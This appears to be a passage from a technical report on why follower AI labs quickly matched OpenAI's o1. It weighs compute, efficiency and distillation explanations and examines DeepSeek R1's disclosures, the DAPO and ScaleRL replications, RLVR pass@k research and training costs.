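The most likely reason for the difference is that labs trying to match o1 in 2024 already had most of what they needed. They could start with a base model they had trained or could download, then add a comparatively short stage of reinforcement learning, whereas matching GPT-3 had required training a very large model from scratch.

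## Three explanations of how followers keep up with the frontier

Followers matched the method behind o1 within months, many with far less hardware than OpenAI. Analysts explain this in three ways. The efficiency view is that methods spread freely and make up for scarce chips, so a lead built on compute shrinks over time. The compute view is that a public method helps every lab, but the labs with the most chips gain the most. The copying view is that followers keep up mainly by training on the outputs of frontier models. Many analysts accept parts of more than one view and disagree about which matters most.

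### Better methods make up for scarce chips

The efficiency view is older than o1. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because data, training methods and architecture determine how much performance a developer gets from each operation. Developers can train on less data if it is cleaner. Fine-tuning a model or having it write out its reasoning improves its performance while adding little to its training compute. A new architecture can change the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did for language models.

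Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On one public leaderboard, the average daily best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. But parameter counts exaggerate the saving in compute. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so the smaller model took about a fifth of the compute, even though it has only about a twentieth of the parameters. Hooker has since made the case again in a second essay, which Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, notes came out just as the large cloud companies were committing another \$500 billion to chips.

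In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects many more companies to build frontier models if progress comes from reasoning methods rather than ever larger pre-training runs, which few can afford. Caputo wrote when pre-training seemed to be running short of data. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published curves on which their pre-training loss keeps falling, as Kaplan shows, so better pre-training still helps.

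Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, apply the efficiency argument to national security. The mirage is the belief that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much compute its developer used. They point out that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, and DeepSeek trained R1, on chips that complied with US export controls, using techniques common in the field. They also describe how the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on processors about a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. The Ukrainian case is good evidence that some weapons need little compute, but we can't infer from it whether a follower can match the best general models.

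Other analysts think the chip shortage itself made Chinese labs efficient. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group credits Chinese labs with making attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, about ten times less complex to compute. Burke says they had to find such a method, while US labs could at first just use more chips. Attention takes more computation as text gets longer, so the saving is especially useful for reasoning models, which generate long outputs. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost of US models, but that US models still have the advantage on the most complex tasks. Bloomberg Intelligence also contrasts plentiful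 chips with efficient methods, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), but its analysts do not predict which will produce better results.

The most specific claim comes from a group of Americans in the AI industry who spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs. *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an article by Azhar and Petrovic on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts China's usable AI compute at an eighth of America's. The visitors expected a lag of more than two years based on scaling laws, which predict performance from compute, but they estimated the actual lag at six to eight months. They concluded that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as the scaling laws predict. This figure is a residual, so it includes the effect of anything else that helps Chinese labs, such as training on American models'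 outputs.

Azhar and Petrovic also explain that the gains accumulate because Chinese labs publish their methods and adopt each other's. For example, DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, which Kimi K3 also uses, spread through the Chinese industry within a year. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks this open sharing makes China the most likely place for a discovery that would put open models ahead. Lambert writes that Silicon Valley's researchers also share technical secrets, but by chatting with friends after work.

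There is also a mathematical reason to expect a lead in compute to wear away. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a scaling law in which loss depends on effective compute $C$:

$$L(C) = 1070\, C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

With this formula, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 0.18 when it starts from $10^{21}$ FLOP, but by only 0.04 when it starts from $10^{25}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader that increases its spending 3.57-fold every year with a "meek" developer that always spends \$1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The difference in loss grows at first, then shrinks towards zero, even though the leader's advantage in compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether this holds for models trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn things that human text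 does not contain.

Whether the gap closes also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same group, proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a benchmark that ends at 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The paper gives the example of two engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so a cheap model eventually becomes good enough. The other wants the agent to complete longer and longer tasks without help, and will always prefer the model with more compute behind it.

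### Compute still decides who leads

A method can spread to everyone and still leave the leader ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show this with a model in which performance $p$ depends on the money $i$ spent on training:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $f_h$ converts money into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while $f_a$ converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over \$1,000 in 2017 and \$5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget produces a better model. Suppose a large company is first to build a model with some new ability. A mid-sized company can afford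 the same ability later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has a much better model.

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that every developer gets each improvement, and that developers can use only AI models they trained themselves. They then relax these assumptions. Leaders tend to increase their budgets faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead. Smaller developers benefit when a leader releases a model's weights or sells access to it. They also catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little with that task since.

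Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, applies similar reasoning to labs with about a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Labs with less compute can catch up only through gains that help them more than the frontier labs, because a gain that helps both equally doesn't narrow the gap. The article examines three ways they could get such gains.

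Poorer labs could invent better methods. A lab that is short of chips has more reason to try risky ideas that save a lot of compute, and it has less to lose if an idea fails than a lab with an enormous training run. But testing ideas also takes compute, and AI labs spend most of theirs on experiments. Richer labs also pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google developed the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI therefore thinks the richer labs are more likely to innovate faster.

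Poorer labs could also replicate frontier labs' inventions, as they did with o1. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to pay for research despite replicating others' methods. Richer labs also learn from poorer ones, as when Meta's researchers adopted MiniMax's CISPO.

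The remaining explanation is that followers train on the frontier models' outputs. Epoch AI considers this the most promising explanation because it clearly favours the poorer labs. It guesses that such training narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. If the ratio of compute between US and Chinese labs has not changed much, that would also explain why the capability gap has been fairly steady. Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and that a big breakthrough could let a poorer lab catch up. It gives reasoning models as an example, so this important exception covers the method behind o1.

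A public method can even increase the leader's advantage. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a $10^{20}$ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a $10^{25}$ FLOP run 4 times as efficient. If two labs adopt such a technique on the same day, the one with more chips gains more.

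Compute could also matter more as AI takes over AI research. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for developing those algorithms. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to speed up their own research by running more copies of the best models than their rivals can. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) credits efficiency for China's rapid progress up to 2025, but suspects that American labs are now pulling ahead again because their AI helps to build better AI.

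### Followers train on the frontier's outputs

A frontier lab spends heavily on experiments, data and failed training runs before it has a good model. Anyone who can use the model can then collect its answers for far less money. On the copying view, followers get around their shortage of chips by collecting these answers. Copying would also explain why they stay close behind without taking the lead, since they cannot copy a model until its developer gives them access to it.

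In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this since 2024. The agencies said the companies bought American subscriptions in bulk and trained on the outputs, and that this allowed DeepSeek to understate its training costs, Osmonbekov reports. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations groundless and attributed the country's progress to its own science and technology.

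The technique works whether or not those accusations are right. Epoch AI found that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, those models could reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with several times less pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed more than a hundred times less. Such a large difference suggests that neither benchmark is a good guide to general ability, and Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a broad range of skills by several times. Distillation also takes relatively little text. Developers can distil R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

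Lambert also thinks constant distillation probably explains much of how open models keep up, but expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns mostly from its own attempts. A follower that has copied a frontier model's answers still needs training environments, software and chips to improve further. Frontier labs can also keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers.

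### How a shared method affects the lag

A simple formula shows why it matters who benefits from a new method. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of the real gap. Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much effective compute as the follower, and both multiply theirs by $G$ every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after $t$ years, when $G^t = R$. In months, that is

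$$\text{lag} = 12 \times \frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

$R$ is the tenfold advantage that Epoch AI discusses. $G$ comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose yearly growth factors of 1.4 for hardware, 2.8 for algorithms and 3.57 for investment multiply to about 14. With $G$ rounded to 15, the lag is about 10 months. The table shows how three kinds of new method would change the lag.

| Effect of the new method | $R$ | Lag in months |
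|---|---|---|
| No new method | 10 | 10.2 |
| Both labs become 3 times as efficient | 10 | 10.2 |
| Only the follower becomes 3 times as efficient | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| The leader becomes 4 times as efficient, the follower 2 times | 20 | 13.3 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, even a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of only 20 months. Lambert suggests that something similar may explain why the American labs' much greater resources have not given them a bigger lead.

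The formula also suggests that the visitors' estimate of Chinese efficiency may be too high. They expected an eightfold advantage in compute to give a lag of two years or more, but the formula gives 9 months when $G$ is 15. To cut that to six to eight months, Chinese labs would need to be only 1.3 to 2.1 times as efficient as American ones, rather than four to seven times. With slower growth, the figures would be closer to the visitors'.

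The formula assumes that growth is steady, that $R$ stays constant, and that capability depends only on a lab's own effective compute, none of which is quite true. For example, a new method makes growth jump. If both labs become three times as efficient on the same day, the follower reaches a level that the leader passed only five months earlier. The lag stays at five months for about five months, then climbs back to ten over the next five. The gap would look smaller for most of a year, although the follower had gained nothing on the leader.

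A lasting speedup keeps leads shorter. The growth rate of Epoch AI's capability index, for example, has nearly doubled since April 2024. Such an index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, according to Fogelson and colleagues. If that also holds for effective compute, $\ln G$ has nearly doubled, and a tenfold advantage that used to give a 10-month lead now gives a lead of just over 5 months.

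$R$ also changes when leaders increase their spending faster than followers. If the leader's budget grows 3.57-fold in a year and the follower's stays the same, $R$ rises from 10 to about 36 and the lag from 10 months to 16. The formula leaves out the time a follower needs to learn about a method and get it working. It also doesn't apply to a follower that relies on copied outputs, whose lag depends mostly on when the leader releases a model and how long it takes to collect the outputs and train on them.

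### Four questions that separate the views

The efficiency view is right only if the published method is sufficient, or nearly so, to reproduce the result. If the result also depends on data, settings or experience that labs keep to themselves, knowledge spreads much less freely than it appears to from the papers.

If a small lab can use the method and improve on it with little compute, scarce chips are not much of a handicap. The compute view would gain support if copying the method took little compute but each further improvement took more than the last.

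The best way to test how much of the followers' ability comes from copied outputs is to look at labs that try to train strong reasoning models without them. If those labs do about as well as other followers, copying is helpful but not necessary. If they fall well behind, much of the credit that analysts give to efficiency belongs to the frontier labs.

If the efficiency view is right, the gap between leaders and followers should have narrowed since January 2025. If the compute view is right, the gap should have followed the ratio of their compute. If the copying view is right, it should stay short for as long as followers have access to the best models. The trend is hard to interpret, because faster progress across the whole field would also reduce the number of months between leader and follower.

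## Whether a published method is enough to reproduce the result

The efficiency view depends on whether a lab that reads about a method can reproduce its result. R1 is a useful case because DeepSeek described part of its method in January 2025, added much more detail eight months later and kept the rest private.

### What DeepSeek disclosed and withheld

In January DeepSeek released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. Its report gave the GRPO formula, the reward rules and the order of the training stages. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, and the report left out most of the settings, including the number of questions in each training step and the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. Another lab could tell from the report what to build, but had to experiment to find settings that worked.

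DeepSeek filled many of these gaps on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to the reviewers, including the kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement gives the size of each set of training questions, the prompts used to clean up the cold-start examples, many settings, and the base models that had failed. For a test run on Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model, it lists a learning rate of 0.000002, a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, and 16 answers to each of 32 questions in every training step.

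Even then, DeepSeek released only a sample of its data. The code it published runs the models but does not train them.

### DAPO and other replications

Of the replications, *DAPO* reveals the most about the missing details, because DeepSeek had tried its own method on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's run scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. The ByteDance and Tsinghua University team behind *DAPO* started with plain GRPO and scored 30%. Other groups were also struggling to match DeepSeek's results, and the team suspected that the R1 report had left out critical details. After the team made five changes, its model scored 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

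| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + leaving out answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | +2 |
| + gradual penalty for very long answers | 41 | +3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | +8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 | |

The team added the changes one after another, so each might have contributed a different amount in another order.

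Two of them deal with answers that reach the length limit. By default, training penalizes every answer that gets cut off, even if its reasoning was sound. The team first left these answers out of the update. It then added a penalty that grows steadily from zero at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

The team needed clip-higher, its asymmetric version of GRPO's clipping, because the model's answers to some questions were becoming nearly identical, which left little variety to learn from. The usual upper limit restricts how much an unlikely token's probability can rise, but it has no effect on a token that already has a probability of 90%, since 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. The team loosened only the upper limit, because loosening the lower one could have let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

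Dynamic sampling replaces questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. As the model improves, it gets more of the training questions right every time, so fewer questions in each batch are useful. If 200 of 512 questions have uniform results, for example, the update depends on only 312. DAPO keeps sampling further questions until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. This takes more generation per step, but the model needed fewer steps, so training took about as long overall.

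Token-level loss changes how much each token counts. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. Suppose one answer has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000. Each answer gets half the weight, so a token in the longer one counts for a tenth as much as a token in the shorter one. The model then learns too little from good long answers, and training barely discourages repetition and gibberish in bad ones. DAPO's token-level loss divides by the total number of tokens, 11,000 here, so every token counts equally. This added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

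The team also had to build its own data. Programs often misread answers that contain roots or fractions, so the team used a language model to rewrite the problems to have whole-number answers. For example, one problem originally had the answer $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$. The rewritten problem expresses this as $k - m\sqrt{n}$, and the new answer is $k + m + n = 19$.

DeepSeek's later disclosures may explain part of the 17-point difference between its run and the DAPO team's plain GRPO run. Both labs generated 8,192 answers at a time and divided them among 16 updates. But DeepSeek allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with 20,480 in DAPO, and used twice the learning rate. A higher limit cuts off fewer answers, and better treatment of overlong answers accounted for 9 of the 20 points DAPO gained. DeepSeek also trained on code and science questions, so the runs differ in too many ways to identify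 one cause.

Other teams used different algorithms. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used plain PPO, reported slightly better results than DeepSeek's run on the same base model in far fewer steps. Liu and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in GRPO's formula and fixed it in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the length of each answer, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training does little to discourage long wrong answers. This may explain some of the growth in length that labs had taken for deeper reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

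Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that the replications make it fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone can produce very high performance. The replications are good evidence that the approach works outside DeepSeek, but they don't show that anyone could have rebuilt R1 from the report, because DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced only DeepSeek's smaller trial run. R1-Zero used a far larger base model and scored 77.9% on the same benchmark.

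### ScaleRL and the ceiling of a recipe

DAPO's results come from training runs of one size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, examined what happens to different recipes as training continues. This is Meta's ScaleRL study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

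$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the share of attempts that are correct after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that $R_C$ approaches but never passes with a given recipe, model and dataset. $C_{mid}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, so a lower $C_{mid}$ means faster learning but not a higher ceiling. $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises.

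Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and got a ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the results stayed close to the curve's prediction. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, would have predicted that the model would eventually solve everything.

The ScaleRL paper compared its own recipe with versions of four published ones, from DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, 0.61. MiniMax's recipe was also stable enough for its later results to match the prediction. The DeepSeek version broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were hitting the length limit.

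That comparison may be unfair to DeepSeek, because the Meta version used the standard clipping value of 0.2, whereas DeepSeek had used 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. Khatri and colleagues also replaced DAPO's dynamic sampling, because refilling batches slowed down their system. They used a larger batch instead and dropped the questions that had the same result on every attempt. So even researchers with ample compute and the published reports tested only approximations of the original methods.

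One of the most valuable details was numerical precision. Rounding differences are one reason the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same token. These differences shift the ratio in GRPO's formula, which should be exactly 1 before an update. MiniMax had found that the problem was worst in the model's final layer, so it computed that layer with 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to their baseline, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the error margin of about 0.02. The fix made little difference to the full ScaleRL recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it did help on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta.

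Changing the loss function, the quantity that training optimizes, also raised the ceiling. CISPO, which caps each token's weight without dropping the token, and GSPO, which applies one ratio to the whole answer, both did much better than DAPO's loss. DAPO's ceiling depended on the exact clipping value, while CISPO worked about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO's published clipping range was too narrow for Meta's model, and a range at least ten times wider worked better. GSPO runs also sometimes collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier version of the model fixed this for the smaller model but not for Scout.

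Most other details mattered less. Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or not at all (as in Dr. GRPO) gave similar results. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, almost every version reached the same ceiling within the error margin, although some took longer. This partly supports the idea that details are interchangeable, but only within a recipe that is already sound.

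ScaleRL, a training recipe from Khatri and colleagues, combines techniques that other labs had published and adds no new algorithm. A follower can now adopt the combination without repeating their experiments, but would still have to write the training system or adapt an open library, because the released code only fits the curves relating performance to compute.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how small experiments can favour the wrong recipe. Suppose a fast recipe and a slow recipe both start at $R_0 = 0.2$ and have $B = 1$. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.52 and a $C_{mid}$ of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow recipe has a ceiling of 0.61 and a $C_{mid}$ of 2,000 GPU-hours.

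| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.360 | 0.337 |
| 2,000 | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| 4,000 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| 16,000 | 0.501 | 0.564 |
| 100,000 | 0.517 | 0.602 |

The curves cross at about 2,560 GPU-hours. A lab that can run each test for only 2,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast recipe and might publish a paper recommending it. In Meta's experiments, larger batches also looked worse early on. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 moved $C_{mid}$ from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900, but it raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645.

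Fitting a curve can show which recipe is better before it pulls ahead, but it still takes a fair amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours of most runs because early results were unreliable, and ran their tests of single changes for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Labs that can't do this depend on richer labs to publish what works at scale, which supports the compute view. But once a richer lab has published the answer, everyone can use it.

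### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Scout's ceiling was 0.71, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so the same recipe can give better results with a larger base model. Some researchers think reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Others think it only brings out abilities the base model already has, in which case a lab with a weak base model would gain little from someone else's recipe.

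Researchers often use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right, to test whether training taught a model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If training raises pass@1 to 80%, the model seems to have learned to solve the problem, but the base model could already solve it in most sets of 256 attempts.

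In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in this way. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models often did better when $k$ was large, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarizes. Training apparently made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve, but also made them lose some rarer solutions. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Yue's group also found that distillation from a stronger model raises pass@k, which suggests that distillation can supply knowledge the base model lacks.

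Spurious Rewards, a paper published that year by researchers led by the University of Washington, reported that training a Qwen maths model with random rewards raised its score on a set of competition problems by about 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Training made it write its reasoning as code more often, which it already did sometimes and which helped it with these problems. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models.

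DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and many smaller replications used Qwen models, which weakens them as evidence for public recipes, because an improvement on Qwen does not prove that a recipe would work on other models. Kimi k1.5 and Magistral are better evidence, since Moonshot and Mistral trained their own base models.

Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) was an early reply to Yue's group. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solutions that the starting model could not find. Earlier studies may have stopped training too soon. But ProRL started with a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the result does not show that long training can make up for not having learned from a stronger model.

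*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) responds more directly by tracking problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. It finds that ordinary RLVR makes a meaningful share of them solvable, but over time the model also loses the ability to solve other problems, which increasingly cancels out the gain. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even though the model has learned to solve new problems. When training used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

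These results still don't prove that the new abilities were absent before training. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so training can nearly always be described as making an existing possibility more likely. A lab mainly needs to know how rare a solution can be before training stops finding it.

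Training can help a model reach very rare solutions by improving the steps that make them up. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR does this, and so builds chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the hard problem about 60% of the time, even if it never saw a correct solution to that problem during training.

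*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard RLVR tends to stay within the base model's limits, because there is nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. It proposes using a curriculum, a planned order of problems, to get past those limits.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and clearly active by the end. The paper presents this as evidence that RLVR builds new reasoning behaviour. The evidence is suggestive, but features that seemed inactive could have been present in the base model and rarely used.

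The two sides may partly be describing different problems. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divided maths problems by how often a base model solved them. On easy problems (30–60% of the time), generating more answers per question mainly made the model more reliable. On hard ones (at most 6.25%), generating more answers helped the model find rare correct solutions and solve more of the problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task.

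If reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability the base model already has, a lab's base model limits what it can gain from a published method, and labs that are good at pre-training keep their advantage. If reinforcement learning can create new ability, a lab with a weaker base model could make up some of the difference with longer training and a well-chosen series of problems. The published method would then be more valuable to labs that are behind, but they would need more compute and data to benefit from it.

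Reinforcement learning works only if the base model gets some of the training problems right. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. DeepSeek succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and in its supplement it advises other researchers to use large base models. Size is not the only factor. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialized maths model that Alibaba had released before o1, and it reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's chat version.

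A lab without a strong base model can download one, as most of the replicators did, but it is then limited to the best base model another company has released. The lab can also fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning, so that the weaker model gets enough answers right to learn from.

### Know-how that papers leave out

Published settings don't always transfer from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models and complain that practitioners still lack a concrete workflow for reinforcement learning. They tested two common additions to the formula, a bonus for keeping outputs varied and a penalty for drifting from the base model. Both helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones, where the model did better without them. The best number of answers per question rose with the compute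 budget and then levelled off, at a point that depended on the base model, the amount of data and the difficulty of the problems. Whether a problem is easy depends on the model, so a lab that copies another's data and settings may still get an unstable run.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes applying published methods with one or a few GPUs. Verma had eight good papers open while a training run was failing, and none explained what to do. Each covered one technique, usually on a much larger model, "with the failures edited out". In one run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a 36-question test ranked the models differently from a 500-question test.

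Papers also rarely explain what order to try things in. Verma recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, then giving partial credit if the model never earns a reward, and rewarding only correct answers if the model starts exploiting the partial credit. When results stop being reproducible, Verma suspects the software that generates the answers. This advice comes from one practitioner's experiments with small models, so some of it may not apply to large ones.

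The most capable labs run into similar problems. The *DAPO* team found that small changes to data or settings can grow into large differences over a run, and that rewards on the training questions often bore little relation to accuracy on new ones. Verma credits GSPO with preventing collapse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Meta could not keep GSPO stable on Scout, a model of this kind. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their code and found none.

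Practitioners eventually publish much of this know-how. Khatri and colleagues, for instance, warn that training usually becomes unstable when 10–15% of answers hit the length limit, and developers can easily monitor that share once they know to look. The DAPO team lost some time because it lacked such know-how, but it still beat DeepSeek's comparable run within two months of R1's release. Verma's guide for developers with only a few GPUs came out in July 2026, 18 months after R1.

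## How much computing power it takes to use and improve the method

Papers leave out know-how, and labs learn much of it by running experiments, which require chips. A lab can repeat a published recipe with a single training run. Matching rivals that train for longer takes more computing power, and finding the next improvement takes many runs, most of which never produce a released model.

### Running the recipe once

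DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, according to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. DeepSeek estimated the cost of all 147,000 GPU-hours at \$294,000, assuming a rental price of \$2 per GPU-hour.

That figure covers only the training that turned DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1. Pre-training the base model took about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or \$5.3 million at the same price, as Epoch AI calculated from DeepSeek's reports. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Scientific American's subheading gave the model's cost as \$300,000, although the article adds about \$6 million for the base model.

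Even the combined sum leaves out much of what DeepSeek spent. It excludes salaries, failed attempts with smaller models, and trial runs with a model of about 30 billion parameters on older A100 chips. The \$2 an hour is also an assumed rental price, which may differ from what DeepSeek paid to buy and run its own hardware.

A lab that follows can avoid many of these costs, because anyone can download V3's weights and read about the approaches that failed. If its first attempt works, \$294,000 is a reasonable estimate of its computing cost.

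Other developers used similar amounts of compute or much less. Nvidia used 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the reinforcement learning of its largest Llama-Nemotron model. Epoch AI converts this to about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, under 1% of the pre-training compute of the Llama model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with only 90 steps of reinforcement learning and 512 answers per step. This took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the model's pre-training compute. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so these low figures depend partly on compute that others had already used.

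Epoch AI estimates that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in total for R1 and, much more speculatively, $4 \times 10^{25}$ for o1. For o1, it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pre-training. The tenfold difference is therefore mostly a guess about how much compute the two base models took. OpenAI has never published how much reinforcement learning o1 needed.

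### Scaling up reinforcement learning

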